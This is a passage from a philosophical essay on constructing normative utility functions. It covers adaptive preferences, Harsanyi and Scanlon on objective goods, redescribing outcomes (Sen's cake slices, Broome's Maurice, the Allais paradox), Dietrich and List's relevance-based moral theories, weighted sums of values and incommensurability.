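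The evidence is mixed. A study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues review found that people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report illness than those in the lowest. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) also describes wealthier Indians as reporting more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die younger. Even if poor people reported more illness than the rich, they could still be underreporting it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's answers with their diagnostic test results and found that the answers substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease.

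But much of this is evidence of ignorance. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a woman who doesn't report it may not know she has it. Harsanyi's informed preferences already cover her case, because she would want treatment if she knew. To show that correcting preferences isn't enough, we need examples of people whose desires have adapted in a way that information wouldn't undo.

Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband abused her. For a time, Vasanti seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but that it was something women had to put up with rather than a violation of her rights. Even then, she would presumably have preferred a marriage without abuse, so a utility function based on her preferences would have ranked that higher. Her sense of what she could demand had adapted, but her preference had not. Similarly, a hungry woman who no longer complains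 would probably take more food if someone offered it. In both cases, adaptation makes a person's reported satisfaction misleading without changing how she ranks the options.

Basing utility on preferences is a problem if a woman who has eaten last all her life comes to prefer a small share, even when there is plenty for everyone. Telling her about nutrition might change her mind, but she may already know that eating more would make her healthier and still think a larger share isn't for her. Harsanyi could ask what she would prefer if she had grown up in a more equal household, but he would then be changing her upbringing as well as her information.

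We also can't reject every preference that has adapted to circumstances. Someone who loses her sight and comes to care more about music has adapted, and few people would disregard her new preference. To explain why her case differs from that of the woman who eats last, we have to say that music enriches a person's life, while having too little food damages it. Adaptation shows that preferences can go wrong in ways that information doesn't fix, but to tell when this has happened, we need some view of what is good for people.

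### Do we want friends because friendship is good?

Harsanyi accepted the goods on the list but disagreed with Scanlon about what makes them good. According to Harsanyi, Scanlon held that people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them, and that their desire isn't what makes it good. Harsanyi argued that we learn friendship is good for us from our own or other people's experience of what friends provide: company, emotional support, fun, practical help, and new interests. He concluded that friendship is good because it satisfies desires that we largely share with other people, owing to our common nature and our common biological and psychological needs. Scanlon admitted that his theory didn't explain what makes substantive goods valuable in themselves, and Harsanyi thought Scanlon had arbitrarily excluded the obvious explanation.

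To support his view, Harsanyi imagined solitary creatures who neither desired company nor could enjoy it. They might see the use of having someone nearby to help in an emergency, but friendship would have no value for them in itself. This seems right, but Scanlon could accept it too. Friendship consists partly in caring about another person and enjoying time together, so these creatures couldn't have friends. Because they lack both the desire and the capacity for enjoyment, the example doesn't show which of the two matters.

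Suppose some creatures have never wanted company, but enjoy it enormously when a storm forces them to shelter together. Company seems good for them. Scanlon can say so directly, and Harsanyi can say that they would have wanted it if they had known what it was like. Now suppose other creatures long for company but get nothing from it when they have it, and go on wanting it even though they know this. Harsanyi has to say that company is good for them, because they want it with full knowledge of the facts. Scanlon can deny it, and his answer seems more natural, although someone might insist that getting what you want is always worth something.

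One of Harsanyi's own examples also fits Scanlon's account quite well. A lonely man realises that his life would be richer if he had a few close friends. At first he looks for them out of self-interest, but then he makes a deliberate effort to care about them for their own sake. He judges that friendship would be good for him before he wants it for itself. Harsanyi could reply that the man is responding to a need he already has. Harsanyi often mentions needs and desires together, but they aren't the same. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it. The sailor would want it if he knew the facts, but the monument builder knows all the facts and still prefers the stone to the food he needs. If needs explain what is good for us, food can be better for the builder than the stone.

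For most people, the two theories support the same list, because most people want what is on it. They can differ over someone who is capable of friendship and understands what it offers but doesn't want it. Harsanyi would leave friendship out of her utility function, while someone who agrees with Scanlon could include it.

### What a list adds to a utility function

The inputs to a function are called its arguments, and a list of goods supplies them. If *h* stands for a person's health, *f* for her friendships, *k* for her knowledge and so on, the utility of an outcome is

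u = F(h, f, k, …).

The items on the list are the inputs to *F*. If having more of each item always makes a life better, *F* rises whenever one item increases and the others stay the same. So one outcome ranks above another if it has at least as much of every item and more of at least one.

For most real choices, a list of goods gives a partial ordering with many gaps. In the smoker's case, the goods that matter include health, control over her own life, and ordinary pleasures. Quitting is best for her health and control, cutting down is second, and carrying on is last. If the order is reversed for pleasure, because she enjoys smoking and withdrawal would be miserable, then no option is at least as good as another in every respect, and all three are unranked. If she has stopped enjoying cigarettes and withdrawal would be easy, the three options might tie for pleasure, and quitting would then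 rank first.

To fill the gaps, we first need a scale for each good that shows how large an improvement is. Friendship has no obvious unit, and "health" combines pain, mobility and much else. We then need weights to set how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of health. Sen accepts that functionings are too diverse to compare directly and that someone has to evaluate them.

Harsanyi objected that if two people have different assortments of substantive goods, Scanlon's theory doesn't determine which assortment is more valuable or which one a rational person should prefer. Nor does it determine how far a person's own attitudes should affect the answer.

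In another of Harsanyi's examples, Peter has the ability to become either a mathematician or a historian. He has a gift for abstract reasoning but chooses history because he finds the study of past human behaviour more attractive. An observer could be right that Peter has misjudged his abilities, his job prospects, or how long his interest will last. But Harsanyi thought it would be quite inappropriate to tell Peter that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable if he has no desire to choose on that basis. Someone who starts from a list of goods can agree, because both careers offer knowledge and accomplishment. She then needs another way to rank the careers, and the obvious one is Peter's own preference.

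This suggests a compromise in which everyone shares one list of goods and each person sets their own weights. It fits Harsanyi's observation that people's basic desires are much the same but their priorities differ, and it works well for Peter, whose choice mainly affects himself. But it doesn't help the villagers with their $500, because if the builder sets his own weights and his monument counts as an accomplishment, he can weight it so heavily that the stone again ranks above food. Anyone who agrees with Scanlon about the builder needs weights that don't come from the builder.

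## Deciding which features of an outcome count

Before the villagers can weigh the builder's hunger against his monument, they have to describe what would happen if they bought him the stone. They could say only that he gets $500 worth of stone, or add that his neighbour went hungry as a result, or that it happened on a Tuesday. Only the features they include can affect the ranking, so describing the outcomes is already part of the normative inquiry.

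### Three slices of cake

A host offers a dinner guest a large, a medium and a small slice of cake. Taking the largest slice would be greedy, so a polite guest may take the medium or the small one. If the host offers only the medium and small slices, the medium one is the largest, so a polite guest may take only the small one. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, adapt this example from Sen to show that a reasonable rule may not fit any ranking of the options.

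Suppose some ranking of the slices did fit, so that a slice is permissible exactly when no slice on offer ranks above it. With three slices on offer, the medium and small slices are both permissible, so neither ranks above the other. With two on offer, the medium slice isn't permissible, so the small slice must rank above it, which contradicts the first case. The proof holds even if the ranking is incomplete or intransitive. Since no ranking of the slices fits, no utility function on the slices fits either.

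We can solve the problem by including in the description of each outcome whether the slice is the largest on offer. A medium slice with a larger one on offer is then a different outcome from a medium slice that is the largest on offer. We can give the number 0 to any slice that is the largest on offer and 1 to any other slice. When the host offers all three slices, the large one gets 0 and the medium and small ones get 1. When the host offers only the medium and small slices, the medium one gets 0 and the small one gets 1. In both cases, the permissible slices are those with the highest number.

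An extra option can also matter because of what the chooser learns from it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays away if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something from the offer of cocaine that she would have wanted to know about his home anyway. The dinner guest learns nothing of this kind from the large slice, but its presence affects whether taking the medium slice is greedy.

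### If every difference counts

The same method can make any behaviour fit a utility function. Dietrich and List prove this by including the entire situation in the description of each option, so that "the medium slice" becomes "the medium slice at this table, on this date, with these other slices on offer". An option described this fully is available in only one situation, so a utility function that assigns 1 to every option a rule permits and 0 to every option it forbids will fit that rule, whatever it is.

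Suppose a guest takes the largest slice on odd dates and the smallest on even dates, for no reason. If the date counts as part of each option, a utility function can fit his choices as well as it fits the polite guest's. He can't violate transitivity, because that would require the same option to appear in several comparisons, and no option appears twice. His utility function only lists his choices, so it gives no guidance about a dinner he hasn't yet attended.

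Some but not all differences between outcomes must therefore count. Being the largest slice on offer seems relevant and the date doesn't, but the axioms don't distinguish between them.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome's *Weighing Goods* describes a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem to run in a circle, but he explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, shows that Maurice's choices fit a ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst:

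1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

Broome worried that if Maurice can always divide outcomes this way, transitivity will never rule out anything. He proposed treating two outcomes as different when something about them could justify preferring one to the other, and as the same otherwise. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to go mountaineering, there are four outcomes and Maurice is consistent. If it isn't, there are only three, and his preferences are circular.

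Broome also suggested allowing any description of an outcome, however detailed, but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. If the fear of looking cowardly doesn't justify one, Maurice must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are circular again.

Broome directed this argument at followers of David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean accepts any preference that is consistent with the person's other preferences. Broome argued in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that this position is unstable. Unless there is a limit on which preferences are rational, consistency rules out no pattern of choices between real options. But accepting such a limit means giving up the Humean view.

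The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice himself cares about. Suppose Maurice could choose between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. He could never face this choice in practice, but if he would rather stay at home, the alternative he turns down matters to him. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or didn't care, they are irrational.

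Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong result for Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she chooses the mountains over home, and she likes Rome even more. But she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she would rather go skiing than stay at home, whatever the alternative. To detect her reason, Dreier would also have to ask about different ways of visiting Rome, and in a more complicated case he might have to ask about every combination of options.

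Even an improved version of Dreier's test would only show what Maurice cares about. Someone could care just as sincerely about whether a slice of cake is on a blue plate. A normative utility function should depend on the plate's colour only if the colour gives that person a reason to choose one slice over another, so Broome's question is the relevant one.

### What "rational" means in Broome's principle

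Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's principle. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits the person's other attitudes, so we need only check that the guest's choices follow a norm of politeness. In a thicker sense, a preference is rational if the attitudes behind it are justified, so we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution.

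Baccelli and Mongin prefer the thin sense because decision theorists mostly work with it. But in that sense, the principle can't exclude the colour of the plate, since a person can consistently prefer blue plates. Only the thicker sense gives the limit that a normative utility function needs, so anyone constructing such a function has to answer the questions about politeness that Baccelli and Mongin set aside.

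Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects any substantial limit on how we describe outcomes. Suppose a woman irrationally prefers blue plates and will pay a little extra for one. Under Broome's principle, her utility function must give the same number to food on a blue plate and the same food on a white one. She would then seem to violate expected utility theory by paying extra, even though doing so serves her desires. Schwarz would give the blue plate a higher number and say that her desire is irrational.

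This describes more clearly what the woman wants. But a normative utility function isn't meant to record a desire she has no reason to have, so it would give both plates the same number. We can therefore accept Schwarz's suggestion that an outcome is everything that would be true if the person acted, and follow Broome's second proposal, which requires equal numbers when nothing justifies preferring one outcome to another. We then make the ethical judgement when we assign the numbers instead of when we describe the outcomes.

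### Regret and the Allais paradox

Redescription can also protect the independence axiom, which concerns uncertain options. The economist Maurice Allais challenged that axiom in 1953 with two choices between gambles. In one version, a person draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls and receives the amount shown, in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
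| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A guarantees a fortune, and also to choose D over C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has the larger prize. No utility function on amounts of money permits both choices. If u(0) = 0, A has the higher expected utility when

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100),

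which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). For D to have a higher expected utility than C, 0.10u(500) must be greater than 0.11u(100), which is the opposite.

A defender of the axiom can say that drawing ball 11 after choosing B is worse than drawing it after choosing D. Someone who chose B gave up a certain fortune and will regret it, while someone who chose D would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, Allais's choices no longer violate the axiom. Broome's principle might well allow this distinction, since regret seems a good reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

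Baccelli and Mongin reply that this redescription is incomplete. A person who chose A and drew ball 5 could also feel regret, because she missed the chance of 500 million. They tried including regret in every outcome, by comparing what the two gambles in a pair would pay on each ball. On each of balls 1–11, A and B differ in the same way as C and D, and on the remaining balls neither pair differs. A rule that chooses the gamble with the smallest maximum regret therefore treats the two pairs alike, so it can't recommend both A and D.

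Disappointment is different because it depends on what the same gamble would have paid if another ball had come up. Baccelli and Mongin show that a rule based on disappointment can recommend A and D, but it violates the principle that the redescription was supposed to save. They conclude that in such cases we have to decide whether to defend the axiom or the choices.

Baccelli and Mongin are less critical of redescription in the cake case. Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008) develops a general theory of choice under social norms. As Baccelli and Mongin explain it, the norm first removes the slices it forbids, and the guest then chooses from what is left. But they find the result trivial. Under one of the usual consistency conditions, a slice that may be chosen from three may still be chosen when it is one of only two on offer. The guest's choices meet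 this condition only because the norm has already removed the medium slice from the pair, so the condition doesn't apply to that slice. Baccelli and Mongin wanted the condition to help explain why the guest should choose the small slice.

Schwarz replies that economists and philosophers are studying different things. Economists want a theory that predicts what people will buy, so they need utility functions on goods or money. A philosopher who wants to know how people should act on their goals has no reason to assume that only money matters. This seems right, and it means that regret can count even if a theory of regret isn't useful to economists. But Baccelli and Mongin's point about incompleteness still applies. If regret counts when the person draws ball 11, it must also count when she draws ball 5, unless there is a reason to treat the two differently.

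### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List propose keeping the slices as they are and recording everything else as properties that an option has in a context. Being small is a property of the slice itself, and being one of three slices on offer depends only on the context. Being the largest slice on offer depends on both the slice and the context, so they call it a relational property.

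On their account, a moral theory has two parts. A relevance function, N, picks out the relevant properties in each context K. It must pick out the same ones in any two contexts that share all their context properties. A weighing relation, ⊵, then ranks sets of properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, then x is permissible when

N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every option y available in K.

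In other words, the relevant properties of x must rank at least as high as those of every option on offer.

In the cake example, the only relevant property is being the largest on offer. The weighing relation ranks having no relevant properties (the empty set, ∅) above having that one, and equal to itself.

| On offer | Large | Medium | Small | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three slices | {largest} | ∅ | ∅ | medium, small |
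| Two slices | – | {largest} | ∅ | small |

For a guest who wants as much cake as politeness allows, the size of the slice is a second relevant property. Her weighing relation ranks any slice that isn't the largest on offer above any slice that is, and otherwise ranks bigger slices above smaller ones. She takes the medium slice when offered three and the smaller one when offered two.

This method can produce a utility function if the weighing relation is complete and transitive, because we can then give numbers to sets of relevant properties, such as 1 for ∅ and 0 for {largest}. Dietrich and List don't require either condition, so some theories in their format have no utility function.

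They also apply the method to a problem inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. A planner can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare, respectively. Going by total welfare, the planner should prefer preventing the considerable impairments to curing the illness, and preventing the slight impairments to preventing the considerable ones. But many people think it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare any number of others a very slight impairment. So the planner's preferences seem to form a cycle.

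The circle disappears if being disrespectful counts as a relevant property. An option is disrespectful when someone would lose far more from it than anyone would lose from some alternative. Preventing the slight impairments is disrespectful only when the planner could cure the terminal illness instead. The weighing relation ranks every option that isn't disrespectful above every option that is, and otherwise follows total welfare. It is transitive and gives the expected answer for each pair. If all three options are available, it recommends preventing the considerable impairments. Temkin takes such cases as evidence that betterness isn't transitive, so his disagreement with this approach depends partly on whether disrespect belongs in the ranking.

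Dietrich and List prove that a set of verdicts fits their format if and only if it meets the following condition for every option x in every context. Suppose that for each option y available in that context, there is some context in which an option with exactly the properties of x is permissible and an option with exactly the properties of y is available. Then x must be permissible in the original context.

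If we admit only the sizes of the slices as properties, the verdicts about the cake fail the condition. When there are three slices, the small and medium ones are both permissible, so the medium slice would also have to be permissible when only those two are available, and it isn't. If we also admit "largest on offer" as a property, the verdicts satisfy the condition, because the medium slice has that property only when there are two slices, and politeness never permits taking the largest slice when a smaller one is available.

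The theorem therefore depends on which properties we admit as candidates. If we admit a property such as "being this slice in this exact situation", any set of verdicts passes, including those of the guest who chooses by odd and even dates. Dietrich and List suggest restricting the candidates to properties that are natural, simple or salient to people, but they don't defend a particular test.

### Restating moral theories as rankings of consequences

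A utility function that represents what ought to be done must give the highest number to whatever is permissible. Whether every moral theory can have such a function depends on whether philosophers can restate each theory as a ranking of consequences, which they call "consequentializing" it.

In an example by Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills the tenth. Jim should accept under a theory that simply minimises deaths, but refuse under one that forbids killing, even though the captain will then kill all ten. We could restate this prohibition as a ranking that places one killing by Jim below ten killings by the captain. But the prohibition also applies to the captain, so he can't use Jim's ranking and needs one that puts his own killings at the bottom.

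Dreier and the philosopher Douglas Portmore allow the ranking to depend on who is acting, and argue that every plausible moral theory can then take this form. Dietrich and List disagree. They call a theory consequentialist only if all its relevant properties belong to the options themselves, and "involves killing by the person choosing" depends also on who is choosing. Even if we allow such properties, the cake case remains a problem, because "largest on offer" depends on the other slices. Dietrich and List see no good reason to dismiss the rule about cake as implausible.

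Another of their examples is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much total welfare as every alternative. Suppose three options would produce 100, 85 and 70 units of welfare. The theory permits both options in a choice between 100 and 85 or between 85 and 70, but only 100 in a choice between 100 and 70. A utility function on amounts of welfare would have to give 100 the same number as 85, and 85 the same number as 70, but give 100 a higher number than 70, which is impossible. If we make "at least 80% as good as every alternative" a relevant property, we can give 1 to options that have it and 0 to options that don't.

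### The same verdicts for different reasons

Suppose Alf and Bert each have a son, Alfie and Bertie, and a moral theory tells parents to give their own child's welfare twice the weight of another child's. One option would give Alfie 5 units of welfare and Bertie 1, and another would give Alfie 2 and Bertie 5. For Alf, the options score 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 and 2 × 2 + 5 = 9, so the theory tells him to choose the first. For Bert, they score 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 and 2 + 2 × 5 = 12, so it tells him to choose the second.

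Dietrich and List describe several ways to explain these verdicts. One treats Alfie's and Bertie's welfare as the relevant properties for both fathers, but changes the weights depending on who is choosing. Another keeps the weights fixed and makes "the welfare of the chooser's own child" a relevant property. Both explanations permit the same acts in every situation the theory covers, so we can't tell from the verdicts which is correct.

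They call this the underdetermination of moral theory by its verdicts, and compare it with W. V. Quine's argument that different scientific theories can explain all the same observations. They also prove that any theory whose relevant properties vary between contexts gives the same verdicts as some theory whose relevant properties are the same in every context. For example, a moral theory might make table manners relevant in some countries but not in others. Another theory, in which "breaks a local custom" is relevant everywhere, could permit the same acts.

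Verdicts still provide some evidence. Once we have decided which properties are candidates, the cake case shows that at least one relevant property must depend on what else is on offer, but not which one. Taking the largest slice might be impolite because it is greedy, or because leaving it is kind to the next person.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Dreier thinks little is at stake when two theories agree on every verdict. Portmore replies that moral theories are supposed to explain what makes acts right, so two that give different explanations are different theories. Dietrich and List think anyone who cares about normative reasons should agree with Portmore.

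Dreier seems right about someone who knows every verdict and only needs to know what to do. But in practice people know the verdicts in only some cases and have to extend them to new ones. If the host is going to throw away whatever the guest leaves, taking the largest slice deprives nobody. A guest who avoided it out of kindness no longer has that reason, while one who objected to greed may still refuse it. The two explanations matched in all the earlier cases but now imply different choices, so whoever builds the utility function needs to know which properties were relevant.

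### Reasons that don't belong in the utility function

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that Dietrich and List never give an informative account of what makes a property relevant. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters would predict the same choice. We could rule it out by defining the relevant properties as those that are your reasons, but then we couldn't use the model to explain what a reason is. If we use the model to build a normative utility function, we therefore still have to judge which properties are relevant, though the model can help us organise those judgements.

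Schwarz also points out that some good reasons don't appear among the relevant properties. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but it will rain whether you carry one or not, so the rain doesn't make one outcome better than the other. Carrying the umbrella is better because you stay warm and dry, even though your arm gets a little tired. Schwarz concludes that some reasons concern what ultimately matters, while others indicate which option is likely to bring it about.

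The utility function should include only what ultimately matters, because the probabilities already account for anything that matters only by making a good outcome more likely. If a clinic has an unusually good record of helping people stop smoking, the smoker has a reason to enrol there, since she is more likely to quit if she does. But the record doesn't make quitting any better for her, so adding it to the value of quitting would count it twice.

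## Combining several values into one ranking

We may know which goods matter, such as health, achievement and relationships, without knowing how much each one counts against the others. The simplest way to rank outcomes is to score each outcome on every good, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. This method assumes that goods combine by addition, and reasonable people may choose different weights.

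### The weighted sum

If *h*, *a* and *r* are a life's scores for health, achievement and relationships, its utility is

u = w₁h + w₂a + w₃r,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive weights that add up to 1. The weights work as exchange rates. If health has a weight of 0.5 and relationships 0.2, a loss of one point of health cancels out a gain of two and a half points of relationships. A weight means nothing without its scale. If we scored health out of 100 instead of 10, we would have to divide its weight by 10 to keep the same ranking.

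The formula works only if the goods are independent, meaning that scores two lives share can't affect which life is better. For example, if two lives differ only in health and achievement, it can't matter whether both are full of friends or both are lonely. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three goods and some technical conditions, any ranking with this property has a utility function that adds up a separate number for each good. Multiplying each score by a weight gives those numbers only if every extra point on a given scale adds the same amount, so that going from 2 to 3 in health counts as much as going from 8 to 9.

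Promises violate the independence condition. Suppose we add the value of Bonnie's Monday to the value of her Friday. On Monday she either promises to babysit on Friday or doesn't, and on Friday she either babysits or goes out with her friends. Babysitting is better if she promised; otherwise, going out is better. But Monday's value is the same however she spends Friday, so it can't affect which Friday option ranks higher. Babysitting would therefore need a value both higher and lower than that of going out, which is impossible.

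In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make this criticism of AI systems that represent what people want as a sum of rewards over time. Such a sum can't easily express the wish to keep a promise or the value of a life that makes sense as a story. As with the slices of cake, the usual remedy is a fuller description, so that "babysitting as promised" gets its own number.

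### Three lives and two sets of weights

Suppose we score three possible lives out of 10 on each good and try two sets of weights, one that favours health and one that favours achievement.

| Life | Health | Achievement | Relationships | Health-heavy weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Achievement-heavy weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
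| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

With the health-heavy weights, A scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.5. B is narrowly ahead of A on those weights and well behind on the achievement-heavy ones. If relationships keep their weight of 0.2, the two lives tie at 6.56 when achievement has a weight of 0.32 and health 0.48, and A ranks higher if more of the weight shifts from health to achievement.

C comes last with any positive weights, because A and B each match C on one good and beat it on the other two. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that C is the worst of the three. Their conclusion about A and B should depend on why the weights are unsettled.

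### If both sets of weights are admissible

The reasons for giving health or achievement more weight may not be enough to single out one set of weights. Sen's intersection approach handles this kind of problem by ranking one option above another only if it ranks higher on every admissible weighting. A and B then both rank above C but are not ranked against each other. Admitting all the weights between the two ends of the range makes no difference, because a life that scores higher at both ends also scores higher everywhere between them.

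No single utility function represents this partial ordering. Giving A and B the same number doesn't work. Suppose A+ is life A with 6.1 for health instead of 6. A+ scores 6.55 on the health-heavy weights and 7.13 on the achievement-heavy ones, so it ranks above A on both. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also rank above B, but it doesn't, because B scores 6.6 on the health-heavy weights.

A set of utility functions does represent the ordering. We can write A as (6.5, 7.1), B as (6.6, 6.2) and C as (4.8, 4.8), and rank one life above another when both its numbers are higher. Rabinowicz notes that lists of numbers like these may be able to represent items that no single number can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention intervals, which would run from 6.5 to 7.1 for A and from 6.2 to 6.6 for B. These overlap, which correctly leaves A and B unranked. But the interval for A+, 6.55 to 7.13,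 also overlaps with A's, so intervals alone would leave A+ and A unranked even though A+ is better on every weighting.

### If one set is correct but we don't know which

Suppose instead that there is a fact about how much health and achievement matter, and we are unsure what it is. Then it makes sense to treat the weights like any other uncertainty and average the scores. If each set of weights has a 50% chance of being correct, A scores (6.5 + 7.1) / 2 = 6.8 and B scores (6.6 + 6.2) / 2 = 6.4, so A ranks higher. B would rank higher only if we were more than 90% confident in the health-heavy weights, because B leads by 0.1 on those weights and A leads by 0.9 on the others.

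Averaging the scores assumes that a point means the same under both sets of weights. Each set corresponds to a small moral theory, and a utility function's unit is arbitrary, so multiplying every health-heavy score by 10 doesn't change how that theory ranks the options. But A and B would then score 65 and 66 under it, and averaging these with their other scores of 7.1 and 6.2 gives 36.05 and 36.1, so B ranks higher. It seems natural to use the original numbers here because both theories start from the same scores and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is much harder if we are unsure whether to believe a theory that counts only pleasure or one that also counts achievement that nobody enjoys, because those two theories have no shared scale.

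The philosopher Stefan Riedener calls for an explanation of what such comparisons between theories amount to in *Uncertain Values* (2021), and he had already proposed one in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020). There he proves a theorem much like Harsanyi's, with theories in place of people. Under matching assumptions, an average of the theories' utilities represents the ranking of options in light of our uncertainty, and that ranking determines how the theories' units compare. For example, suppose someone gives the two sets of weights equal credence and judges A and B equally good in light of her uncertainty. Then B's lead of 0.1 under the health-heavy weights must be as large as A's lead of 0.9 under the achievement-heavy weights, so one health-heavy point equals nine achievement-heavy points.

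This gives the comparison a clear meaning, but the judgement about A and B has to come first. Someone who doesn't know how to rank A and B under uncertainty could work out the ranking only from firm judgements about other cases.

Whether to use averaging or intersection therefore depends on whether the values have a correct exchange rate. If they don't, and two sets of weights are both admissible, averaging them would produce a ranking of A and B that no reason supports. But if one set is correct and we don't know which, leaving A and B unranked ignores the fact that A beats B by much more under one set than it loses by under the other.

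### The case for incommensurable values

Philosophers who doubt that there is always a correct exchange rate between values describe some values as incommensurable. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

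The standard example comes from Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, the same legal career with slightly more pay would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither of the original careers is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. This is the small-improvement argument, and A+ has the same role in the example of the three lives. We built the gap into that example by admitting two sets of weights, whereas Raz's argument is meant to show that such gaps exist.

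Elizabeth Anderson bases her argument for incommensurability on the purpose of valuing. In her view, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. She thinks many comparisons have no practical use. Ranking every work of art by its overall merit would be boring and pointless. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim rather than rank the options. And if the only way to save your dying mother were to give up a friendship, you would ordinarily think about what you owe to each of them, not about which is worth more.

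Ruth Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare goods that Anderson thinks there is no good reason to compare, and that few choices are suited to being made on a whim. She also denies that two goods need a value in common before we can compare them. These replies are fairly strong against the claim that comparisons are pointless, since a museum with money for only one painting has to compare the paintings it could buy. Anderson's example of the mother is harder to answer this way. But it may show only that duties are the relevant consideration, and then we would still have to weigh them.

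In another argument, Raz considers the offer of a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month, which would make most people indignant. He thinks that refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of what it takes to be a companion. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be making a mistake. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. If Raz is right, any utility function that puts a price on companionship misdescribes it.

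Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but not the conclusion that the options are beyond comparison. She thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. A small improvement in one respect can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

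Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar steps would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Even if Chang is right, two options on a par can't have equal utilities, because a small improvement to one would break the tie. A single utility function therefore can't represent parity, just as it can't represent a gap.

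### Could the gaps be vagueness or ignorance?

Broome thinks the apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one. On this view, it is not settled whether one of them is better or they are equal, but none of these possibilities is false. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that we can't tell from Raz's example which account is right, because we would react the same way to the slightly better legal career in either case.

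Broome also has a positive argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. It relies on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples and advises caution about the conclusion. Others argue more simply that everyone already accepts vagueness, so we shouldn't add a more mysterious relation to explain the same cases.

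This dispute makes less difference to a utility function than we might expect. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise could correspond to one of the admissible weightings. "A is better than C" is then true on all of them, while "A is better than B" is true on some and false on others. Someone who believes in incommensurability can use the same set of functions and say that A and B are unranked.

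A third explanation is that the careers have an exact order but we don't know enough to find it. If so, we should average over the possibilities. But our ignorance would have to be unusual, because the puzzle remains even when we imagine knowing every ordinary fact about both careers.

### Choosing when a ranking has gaps

Sen distinguishes optimizing, which means choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, from maximizing, which means choosing an option when no alternative is better. Neither life A nor life B is at least as good as the other, so a person choosing among A, B and C cannot optimize but can maximize by choosing A or B rather than C. Chang has a stricter view, that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, though she counts parity as such a relation.

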